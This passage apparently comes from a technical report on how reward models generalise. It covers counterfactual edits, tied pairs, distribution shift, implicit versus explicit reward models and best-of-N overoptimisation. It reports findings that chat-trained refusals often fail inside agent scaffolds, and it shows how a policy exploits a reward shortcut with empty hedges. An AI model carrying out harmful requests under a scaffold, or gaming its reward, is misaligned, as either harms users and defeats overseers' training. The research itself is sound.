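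The method then adds tied pairs, mainly by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the reward model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Mao and colleagues found scores that hardly depend on the question, and the ties address this problem.

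The linear example shows why ties could remove an unidentified shortcut. Suppose an upgraded ibuprofen answer states a relevant uncertainty and is 60 words longer, so d = (1, 3). If the question is instead about museum opening hours, doubt about ibuprofen is no longer relevant, so d = (0, 3) and the tie pulls the weight on length towards zero. But this works only if the model's feature tracks whether the doubt is relevant. If the feature responds to any doubtful wording, the tie will reduce its weight too. Ties could also weaken a reasonable preference for clear writing, which improves an answer to any question it addresses.

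Srivastava and colleagues built reward models on Gemma-2-9B, with and without the added pairs. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, adding the pairs barely changed accuracy on pairs from the original source (74.6% to 74.0%). It raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench, and from 61.5% to 69.8% on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's test pairs in ways that should preserve their meaning. Testing only on pairs from the original source would have missed both gains.

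In a separate comparison, the version with single-attribute edits and no ties was less robust than every version with ties, so the edits alone must have left some shortcuts in place. A mathematical analysis in the paper suggests that the method can handle a very large number of shortcuts, but it assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that real edits do change shortcuts. For example, adding an admission of doubt makes a response longer.

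### One matched pair

The case for control is strongest in the linear model. The pairs with d = (1, 3) taught it to score the longer bluff above the short honest answer. We can add to them one pair matched for length, with d = (1, 0).

The matched pair's score difference is w₁ and every other pair's is w₁ + 3w₂. The maximum-margin direction maximises the smaller of the two for weights of a given size. Positive weight on length would help only the other pairs, and negative weight would hurt them. Either would leave less weight for w₁. The best direction is therefore (1, 0), which puts no weight on length, and the short honest answer now beats the longer bluff. This is true even if the other 9,999 pairs all have d = (1, 3). A single counterexample is therefore enough in the long run, and a developer doesn't have to remove the shortcut from the whole dataset.

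However, training may take a very long time to reach that long-run result. Suppose it has reached weights of (0.5, 1.5). The matched pair now has a score difference of only 0.5, and its push of 0.38 is about 56 times that of any other pair, but the other 9,999 pairs have a combined push of about 67. A single pass would end with weights close to (1, 3). More than two thirds of the pairs would need to match in length for the first step from zero to favour the short honest answer over the longer bluff. A neural network could also memorise the matched pair.

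The developer must also know what to match. Suppose every chosen response opens with "It depends" and no rejected response does. With that phrase as a third feature, the two kinds of pair have d = (1, 3, 1) and d = (1, 0, 1), and the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0, 1). This direction gives length no weight, but it gives the phrase as much weight as honest doubt. An honest answer that expresses its doubt in other words therefore gets the same score as a bluff of the same length that opens with "It depends". Adding more pairs matched for length would not change this.

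Matching two answers on length can create new differences between them. To make the cautious ibuprofen answer as short as the confident yes, the writer might have to cut the explanation about the kidneys, which makes the answer less informative. Lengthening the confident yes instead means adding filler.

### Marks left by the writer

Opposed instructions can affect the whole style of a response. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of responses written under opposed system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Several of these prompts differed by one word, such as "honest" and "dishonest", much as Yang and colleagues recommend. During DPO training on the pairs, the policy's implicit scores ranked 97% to 98% of them correctly by step 100. With the paper's own method, which alters the model's internal state while it writes each response, the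 figure at the same step was about 70%.

The policies learned much less from the easier pairs. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model judge to compare a policy's answers with those of a reference model. Before DPO, the Llama 3 policy won 5.6% of these comparisons, after adjustment for length. Training on opposed prompts raised this to 5.9%, while the team's own method raised it to 16.1%. A Qwen2 policy started at 10.0% and scored 9.8% after training on opposed prompts and 17.2% with the team's method.

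Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned superficial cues, such as an excess of polite phrases in the chosen responses. This is plausible, but they did not identify the cues and were comparing a rival technique with their own. Yang and colleagues got good results with a similar technique, using different models and a separate reward model, so opposed prompts don't always fail. Still, almost perfect accuracy early in training is a reason to look for an obvious difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

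In CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo edited every chosen response and no rejected one, so a reward model that could detect GPT-4-turbo's editing could predict every label. Crome partly avoids this by editing in both directions. The edited answer is better after an upgrade and worse after a degradation, so editing alone doesn't reveal the label. But upgrades and degradations may each have a recognisable style.

### What edited examples taught text classifiers

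Researchers tried the same idea on text classifiers before they applied it to reward models. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to revise texts so that the correct label changed, while keeping each text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The originals and revisions together form counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained on both to judge whether a text was positive or negative relied less on irrelevant features, such as mentions of a genre, than those trained on either alone.

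A second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier labels whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guess, but Kaushik and colleagues found that one trained on ordinary data scored 69%. After training on the combined data it scored 44%, so the edits had removed much of the shortcut. When classifiers were given both sentences, training on 8,300 examples that included revisions gave 67.1% accuracy on revised test examples, slightly above the 64.3% from 500,000 ordinary ones. On ordinary test examples, the mixture gave lower accuracy than 8,300 ordinary training examples did, 73.5% compared with 77.8%.

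In the same experiments, what a classifier learned from one kind of revision transferred poorly to the other. A classifier trained on revised premises scored 66.3% on new revised premises but 50.1% on revised hypotheses. One trained on revised hypotheses scored 67.0% on revised hypotheses and 47.4% on revised premises.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how minimal edits can hide useful features from a classifier. Several features of a text may be good evidence for its label, but an editor who avoids unnecessary changes alters only one or two. The others stay the same while the label flips, so they appear unrelated to the label. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that adding the edited examples can make predictions worse than leaving them out if the edited features carry too little of the useful information.

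They then sorted real edits by type and trained classifiers on 1,400 examples at a time. Each set of edits came with its originals, and a set of ordinary examples served as the baseline. The table gives accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training examples | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
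| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on either replaced words or inserted words helped with the same type of edit but hurt on the other two. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better. Results varied by up to about five points between random seeds, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. On a question-answering dataset, training on some types of edit did improve accuracy on others.

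Hypotheses containing a negation word such as "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edits strengthened this shortcut. On examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training data and 55.7% with edited data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding edited examples to a small starting set helped on text from other sources, but adding the same number of ordinary examples helped just as much. The edited examples sometimes made classifiers less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

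These were classifiers, and narrow edits may harm a reward model more because its loss depends only on differences within a pair. Suppose that in ordinary pairs the better medical answer tends both to admit uncertainty and to notice that the patient is pregnant. Training on those pairs increases the weight on both features. In a controlled contrast on uncertainty, both answers give the pregnancy the same attention, so in the linear model the weight on that feature doesn't change. If none of the catalogue's five contrasts covers attention to pregnancy, training a reward model only on the catalogue provides no direct evidence that it matters.

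### Judgement across a long task

Good judgement over a long task is harder to capture in a controlled contrast than admitting uncertainty, which can fit in one sentence. For example, an assistant might spend an afternoon reviewing a patient's medication, with access to years of records. At step 12 it finds two records with conflicting doses for the same drug. It can stop and ask the clinic, or assume the newer record is right and continue.

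No minimal edit turns the worse review into the better one. If the developer rewrites only step 12, the review stops making sense because the later steps still rely on an assumption that the assistant no longer made. Rewriting everything that follows from the change is closer to the strict counterfactual, but the two reviews may then differ in hundreds of ways, so they no longer form a controlled contrast.

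One compromise is to cut both reviews off after step 12, so that they differ only in the decision. But the reward model may then learn only that asking is better than assuming. Good judgement also includes recognising when a discrepancy is too trivial to raise with the clinic. The catalogue would need similar cases in which continuing is right, and someone would have to identify them without seeing how the rest of the review turned out.

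Another compromise is to let both versions run to the end and prefer the one with the better result. This judges the decision by its consequences, but a single outcome depends heavily on luck. Suppose asking the clinic leads to a correct review 70% of the time and assuming leads to one 60% of the time. If each version runs once, only the version that asks succeeds in 28% of pairs, only the version that assumes succeeds in 18%, and the results are the same in the other 54%. The better decision therefore wins only 61% of the pairs that produce a label. A developer can average this noise away with many runs, but each one takes the assistant a whole afternoon's work.

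### How narrow to make a contrast

Bluffing about a drug interaction suits narrow contrasts. A writer can remove the bluff without changing much else in the answer, and the developer already knows that length could also explain why one response is preferred. A weak judge might also mislabel ordinary pairs, because a confident wrong answer can look better than a hesitant right one. Here, a pair of responses matched on everything but the bluff gives the reward model information it would rarely get from ordinary samples.

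Repeating the same contrast soon adds little. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on text from another source improved. Adding more examples with the same mix of edits helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better. For the medical catalogue, this suggests adding a sixth contrast instead of a tenth wording of each pair.

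Freer rewriting is another way to add variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser, more natural rewrites improved sentiment classification on unfamiliar kinds of text more than minimal edits did. In a preference dataset, though, looser rewrites make each label harder to interpret, because more has changed between the two responses.

Developers can also keep ordinary pairs in the mixture, as Crome does, so that the reward model still learns about qualities that nobody thought to contrast. This matters more if the pretrained model already picks up many of those qualities. In Joshi and He's experiments, BERT, an older language model, was about as accurate on another source when trained on edited data (60.2%) as on ordinary data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, was less accurate with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Crome's gains with a much larger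 model show that edits can still help after stronger pretraining, but Crome combined them with ties and the original preference pairs. A developer can check whether tight matching has taught the model anything beyond the listed contrasts by leaving one contrast out of training and testing on it.

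## The kinds of shift and the failures each produces

A developer who has trained a reward model on the medical catalogue will use it to score answers that the catalogue's makers never planned for. What goes wrong depends on what has changed. Three things have to happen before a labelled pair exists: somebody asks a question x, somebody writes two responses y and y′, and a judge picks one. The probability of a particular pair with a particular label is therefore a product:

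P(x) × P(y, y′ | x) × P(label | x, y, y′)

New prompts change only P(x). Taking responses to the same prompts from another source changes only P(y, y′ | x). A new standard of judgement changes only P(label | x, y, y′), so the same two responses to the same prompt can get the opposite label.

A new contrast is a special case of new responses in which the two answers still differ in the intended trait, but the trait takes a form that appeared in no training pair. A new setting changes what x and y are. In a task with tools, x is a growing record of files, messages and results rather than a question, and y is a series of actions.

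| Shift | Case from the medical catalogue | Likelier failure |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | People ask about tenancy law or arithmetic | Overgeneralisation |
| New responses | Another model answers the ibuprofen question in its own style | Undergeneralisation |
| New contrast | The worse answer backs its claim with a study that doesn't exist | Undergeneralisation |
| New setting | The assistant updates a patient's medication record using software tools | Undergeneralisation |
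| New standard | Hospital pharmacists, who know the usual cautions, judge the answers | Overgeneralisation |

The last column is an inference from how reward models learn, not a measured rate.

### Bluffing about law and hedging about arithmetic

A reward model undergeneralises when it fails to apply a learned preference where it should. For example, it might score honest doubt above a confident guess on questions about drugs, but do the reverse on a question about how much notice a landlord must give. It overgeneralises when it applies the preference where it should not, such as by scoring a hedged answer to 17 × 6 above a plain "102".

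One shortcut can cause both failures. Suppose the model has learned to reward advice to consult a professional, which appears in most of the cautious medical answers. It then gives no credit to an answer that says the notice period depends on the contract but doesn't mention a lawyer. It also scores "about 102, but check with a professional" higher than "102".

With new prompts, overgeneralisation seems more likely. Wherever the catalogue's contrasts cover admitting uncertainty, the preferred response is the one that admits it. A reward model that hardly uses the question, like the one Mao and colleagues tested, will then prefer such responses for every question.

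Average accuracy can hide the difference between a consistent preference and random guessing. A test might contain 100 pairs about law, in which admitting doubt is right, and 100 about arithmetic, in which it is wrong. A model that always favours the answer that admits doubt would score 50%, which is also the expected score for random guessing.

### New questions and new answers

An early attempt to measure prompt and response shifts separately used translation. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a public reward model trained on English texts and their summaries. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, tested each language separately and averaged the results.

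They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 choices, about 80 should be right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of choices with similar confidence.

| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
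| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made the model overconfident. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. The small loss from new prompts therefore doesn't by itself show that the model generalises to them, because a model that barely uses the prompt would also lose little accuracy. Much of a summary's quality can be judged without the original text, but whether a patient needs a warning depends on what the patient asked.

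When LeVine and colleagues randomly changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavier changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. A reward model's confidence may therefore be most misleading on responses that differ only slightly from its training data, such as those of a new chatbot that writes fluent English in a somewhat different style. The researchers don't claim that random edits resemble any real shift, and they note that the original labels may no longer be correct for badly garbled text.

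They tried to detect shifted pairs from the two reward scores alone. Their detector scored a randomly chosen pair with translated summaries as more unusual than a randomly chosen English pair about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For translated prompts the figure was 63%. The detector uses the absolute size of the reward scores, which the training loss does not constrain, so a developer can't assume it will work equally well on another reward model.

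### Why rewording hurts an implicit reward model more

An implicit reward model (a policy trained with DPO) and an explicit one (with its own scoring layer) can share a starting model, training pairs and loss, so one might expect them to generalise equally well.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three starting models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on the same dataset and five others. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on data from the same source and more than 90% on data from other sources. Across five shifted settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

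Two of those settings tested prompt shift and response shift separately. For prompt shift, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, but a newer model wrote the answers. The explicit model did better in both settings.

The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues had a policy write new answers, used a reward model to label them, and trained the policy on the new pairs. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 started at 10.1%. After two rounds, it was 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit model.

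Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the way a training step on one answer changes the score of another. They simplify by holding the network's internal states fixed, so that training changes only the final layer. If h(x, y) is the internal state after reading prompt x and response y, one step on a pair changes an explicit model's score for some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ by:

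change in score = η × (1 − P) × h(x̄, ȳ)·[h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

Here η is the step size and P is the probability the model currently assigns to the recorded choice. The score of ȳ rises if its internal state is closer in direction to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Wording affects this change only through the internal states. Pretrained networks tend to represent "I'm unsure" and "I'm uncertain" similarly, so rewarding one also raises the other's score.

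An implicit model's score is built from the probabilities of individual tokens, which must sum to one at each position, so raising one lowers others. Suppose that after "I am" the policy gives "unsure" and "uncertain" a probability of 0.4 each. A training pair raises "unsure" to 0.6, and the probabilities of all the other words shrink in proportion, leaving "uncertain" at 0.27. With β = 0.1, the implicit score of "unsure" rises by 0.04 and that of "uncertain" falls by 0.04. A pair meant to reward honest doubt has therefore penalised an equally honest phrase.

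Razin and colleagues derive the general version of this effect. When two tokens differ but each would fit in the other's place, the term linking them can be negative, so training on a chosen response can lower the score of its paraphrase. They also prove that if every response is a single token and the internal states are fixed, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on responses outside its training data. An explicit model can still rank these responses correctly if the maximum-margin direction learned from the training pairs ranks them correctly.

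Their first experiment resembles a very small catalogue. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward model on four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models' preference reversed when the wording changed.

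The results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. The next table averages results across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the researchers created rewording shifts by paraphrasing the test responses or translating them into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, the rewording shift was another set of mathematics pairs, and the new subjects were chat and code.

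| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception to the claim that implicit models generalise worse. Implicit models did about ten points better than explicit ones when trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Lin and colleagues tested mostly on other collections of chat answers and summaries, where differences in wording may have mattered more than differences in subject. That could explain why their explicit models did better so consistently.

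In a test by Razin and colleagues, an implicit model learned to judge answers without learning to write them. The task was a puzzle whose answer is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told right from wrong in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but never produced a correct route itself. This counts against the rival explanation that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

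For the medical catalogue, how much wording matters therefore depends on the training method. Ten wordings of every pair add little information for a model that already represents their shared meaning, but they may keep a policy trained with DPO from learning to prefer one phrase for expressing doubt over another.

### A familiar fault in a form never shown

Unlike rewording, a new contrast changes the form the fault takes. In the catalogue's rejected answers, the bluff is an overconfident yes. Suppose two answers to the ibuprofen question both say "it depends", but one supports this with an invented study. A person would recognise that inventing a study, like saying yes too confidently, is a way of claiming more knowledge than the writer has.

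A reward model trained to penalise one of these faults may not penalise the other. The linear model's weight on invented studies never changed, and Joshi and He's text classifiers often got worse on types of edit that they had not trained on, so we would naturally expect undergeneralisation here. A pretrained network might still represent both faults as "claims more than it knows", in which case training on one would affect the other. The developer can't find out from the catalogue, because it contains only one of the faults.

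### From answering a question to doing a task

A preference learned in chat has further to travel when the assistant starts to act. Developers turn a language model into an agent by surrounding it with software, called a scaffold, that feeds it information, stores notes for it and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, name two assumptions behind judging such agents by how the bare model answers written scenarios:

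- Scaffold-generalisation assumes that the model's answers to descriptions match its behaviour in real situations when it runs inside a relevant scaffold.
- Situation-generalisation assumes that its behaviour carries over with enough confidence from one relevant real-world situation to another.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young then apply the same two ideas to training. Training-scaffold-generalisation is the assumption that a model which has learned desirable behaviour in training will also behave desirably inside the scaffolds that people use. Training-situation-generalisation is the same assumption about the real situations it will face. A developer who trains on chat pairs and then releases an agent relies on both. They concentrate on scaffolds, which they think researchers have neglected, and list four differences between chat and agents across which a preference would have to hold.

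The inputs differ because a catalogue question states the relevant facts, while an agent must find them. A patient might tell a chatbot that they take blood-pressure tablets, but an agent updating the patient's record has to notice this in a scanned letter, among appointment reminders and parking notes. The outputs also differ, because a chatbot can write "it depends on the tablet", but an agent filling in a field marked "compatible" has to choose yes or no, or stop to check.

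An agent also acts many times and sees the results, so an early mistake affects what it does next, and each step may look fine on its own. The scaffold changes how the model works through a problem by prompting it to plan, splitting up the task and supplying memories of earlier steps.

Undergeneralisation is the main worry. If the reward model learned to reward expressions of doubt, it has nothing to score when the agent bluffs by making an unchecked entry in a database. Overgeneralisation is also possible. For example, the agent might ask the clinic to confirm every spelling variation in a drug's name.

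The most direct evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that language models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out inside a scaffold, even without a prompt designed to get round their training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that use a web browser. The developers presumably trained the refusals mostly in chat, so these results fit a failure to generalise across scaffolds. But the experiments tested only finished policies, so they can't show whether the reward or the later training was at fault.

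The evidence from scaffolds is weaker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point to scaffolds that greatly increase a model's abilities, such as one that raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a scaffold changes what a model does, but not that a preference learned in chat stops applying. They call the evidence preliminary and say the size of the gap in alignment is unknown.

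The obvious response is to train on tasks with tools, as some researchers recommend. This takes more computing power and labour, and long tasks are hard to judge. It also covers only the scaffolds used in training, while customers who buy access to a model can build their own.

### When the judge changes

The pharmacists in the table want a dose and an interaction code, and they consider the advice to "ask a pharmacist" clutter. Some labels therefore reverse, even if the questions and answers are exactly those in the catalogue. A reward model that still scores the explained caution higher has overgeneralised. Representing the answers better would not help, because the model's input contains no sign that the judge has changed.

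*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, tests an easier version in which the prompt states the standard. It starts from four responses to the same request in different styles. For each response, a language model writes a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. Two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each averaged 70.0% and 64.7% accuracy on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If reward models often miss a standard stated in the prompt, they are unlikely to adapt to an unstated one.

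Le and colleagues studied a more realistic mixture of shifts by training on one preference dataset and testing on others that measure broadly the same thing. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Within each category, the datasets differ in their prompts, response sources and judges. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several people, and its preferred responses average 389 tokens. Anthropic's helpfulness data has simple human choices and much shorter preferred responses, averaging 56 tokens. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback.

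In the simplest part of their study, which is closest to ordinary reward modelling, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset's original labels and measured its accuracy on all three helpfulness datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
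| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each test, the model trained on the same source did best, by 4 to 12 points. The loss also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Training on HelpSteer3 prepared a model less well for Anthropic's data than for UltraFeedback. Harmlessness was an exception, since models trained on either of the other two datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on the PKU-SafeRLHF test. A shift doesn't always lower accuracy, because some test sets are easier and some training sets are more informative.

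Le and colleagues mainly asked whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one. They trained a weak teacher on the original labels of half the training data, had it label the other half, and trained a strong student on the teacher's labels. They defined two measures of transfer. The absolute out-of-distribution gain is the student's accuracy on the new dataset minus the teacher's. The net transfer score is this gain minus any shortfall in the student's accuracy, relative to the teacher's, on the original dataset.

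For example, a Qwen teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.74% on that dataset and 67.42% on UltraFeedback, which was out of distribution. Its student scored 72.68% and 67.59%. The student gained 0.17 points on UltraFeedback but lost 3.06 on HelpSteer3, so the net transfer score is −2.89.

With plain training, students beat their teachers on the new dataset in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 5.8 points. The net transfer score was negative twice, both times for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. Gains on the original dataset did not reliably predict gains on the new one. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that data but gained nothing on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A Qwen student scored 0.4 points below its teacher on UltraFeedback, its original dataset, but 3.6 points above it on HelpSteer3.

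Both measures compare the student with a teacher that faces the same shift, so a poor reward model can still score positively. For example, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 1.5 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data to reach 54.4% accuracy. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts, responses and judging policies all changed together, so the study cannot isolate which change hurt performance.

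### Staying close to the pretrained features

One proposed remedy is to limit how much preference training changes the network. Pretraining on a wide range of text gives a model features that apply to many subjects, and training on a narrow set of pairs can distort them. The new scoring layer makes this worse because it starts with random weights, and the first gradients pass through it into the rest of the network.

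Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the network's ability to write text while it learns to score. Their method, GRM, retains the original layer that predicts words alongside the new scoring layer and trains both on the same internal states:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The weight α sets the balance. In the simplest version, which was also the most stable, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the chosen responses a higher probability.

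In reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 400,000 pairs from a large public mixture, GRM raised accuracy on pairs from the same source from 72.1% to 73.2%. The gains elsewhere were larger, from 73.4% to 79.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and from 71.2% to 73.4% on human judgements of chatbot answers. With only 40,000 training pairs, accuracy on the same two tests rose from 70.3% to 78.7% and from 69.1% to 73.0%. This is encouraging for catalogues, which cover little content even when they contain many pairs.

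Freezing the pretrained features completely was worse than ordinary training. With 400,000 pairs, the frozen version scored 63.8% on the original source and 66.4% on the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness test. The pretrained features have to change somewhat to be useful for judging answers.

GRM did not help everywhere. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the same version of the 2-billion-parameter model fell from 65.3% to 65.2% accuracy with the larger dataset and from 64.8% to 61.5% with the smaller one, although a variant with a simpler scoring layer did improve. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the larger dataset, accuracy on the safety part fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. An ensemble, which required training three ordinary reward models, slightly outperformed GRM on the human judgements of chatbot answers, with 73.7%.

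Anchor, Le and colleagues' more direct remedy, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the average squared distance between the two models' internal states as they process the responses. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, this raised the student's gain over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. In one representative run, it added about 14% to training time. The weakest of the three penalties they tried worked best, which fits the poor results from freezing the features in GRM.

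Across the 24 transfers, Anchor beat plain training in 18, tied in one and did worse in five. Its only negative net transfer score, −2.6, came when Qwen was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. The teacher's labels were not the problem either, since a strong Qwen model trained on the original labels also scored below the weak teacher on that test, with 58.4% against the teacher's 59.4%.

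On average, plain students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the new dataset's correct labels, and Anchor students scored 5.5 points below it. A strong model trained on the old dataset's correct labels scored 5.2 points below it. This suggests that Anchor removed most of the extra loss caused by the weak teacher's labels, but very little of the loss caused by changing datasets.

Neither GRM nor Anchor can add information that the pairs lack. If a pretrained network represents both honest doubt and hedging phrases well, staying close to it preserves both features, and a reward model trained on the medical catalogue still rewards them equally. Staying close also doesn't solve a change of judge, because features that describe an answer accurately don't determine whether a patient or a pharmacist should prefer it.

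## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned preference

New prompts, new writers and new judges are external sources of distribution shift for a reward model. Training a policy against the reward model causes a further shift, even if the prompts and the judge stay the same, because it moves the policy towards high-scoring responses that may be rare in the catalogue.

This shift can be large because the optimal policy under a drift penalty weights each response by a factor of e^(r/β). Suppose one answer in 10,000 is an empty hedge, which qualifies every sentence and never answers the question, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. With β = 0.5, its relative weight is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and empty hedges become 69% of the policy's answers. According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), the trained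 policy's performance therefore depends on the reward model's errors under these exponential weights, not on its ordinary average error.

### Picking the best of 100

Best-of-N sampling shows the same effect without training the policy. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers are empty hedges, and the reward model always scores them highest but ranks all other answers perfectly. If the user receives the highest-scoring of 100 answers, it is an empty hedge whenever at least one of the 100 is, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time.

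This fault would barely lower the reward model's score on an accuracy test. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one empty hedge, so the model still ranks about 98% of pairs correctly.

We can compare the first reward model with a much less accurate one whose errors are random. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every empty hedge has a quality of −2. The second reward model scores answers from a policy that writes only ordinary ones. Its score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same standard deviation, so it ranks only 75% of pairs correctly.

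| Answers sampled | Chance of an empty hedge | Average quality, 98% accurate with a shortcut | Average quality, 75% accurate with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | −2.00 | 2.29 |

With ten samples, the more accurate reward model does slightly better than the noisy one. With 100, it does worse than picking an answer at random, while the noisy one is still improving. The noisy model's random errors make selection less effective, but the more accurate model relies on a shortcut that steers selection towards bad answers.

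### Coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a small average error leaves room for this kind of failure. They define a reward model's error ε² as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, on responses that the starting policy writes. They also define how well the starting policy covers a better policy π*:

C = average, over responses y that π* writes, of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

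If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If π* writes only the best 1% of the starting policy's answers, in the same proportions, C is 100. Huang and colleagues show that, for any method of choosing a response and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model for which the method falls short of a policy with coverage C or less by at least ¼√(C × ε²). With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

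An average squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 on one response in a hundred and no error on the rest. If the responses that matter are in that hundredth, the average is a poor guide to the error on them. The theorem describes the worst case, so a given reward model may do much better.

A coverage condition excludes such cases by requiring the data to include what the policy may come to do. A catalogue can fail this condition before training starts. Huang and colleagues measure the error on the starting policy's responses, but a catalogue's responses are often written by another model, under instructions that the policy will never receive. Few of them may answer the ibuprofen question the way the policy usually does.

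The coverage a developer needs also depends on the training method. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, need the data to cover every response that any policy might give. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies that have drifted a limited amount from the reference model. Intuitively, an online algorithm samples the policy's current answers and can penalise their drift directly, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the pairs.

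### From the 2022 curves to forecasts

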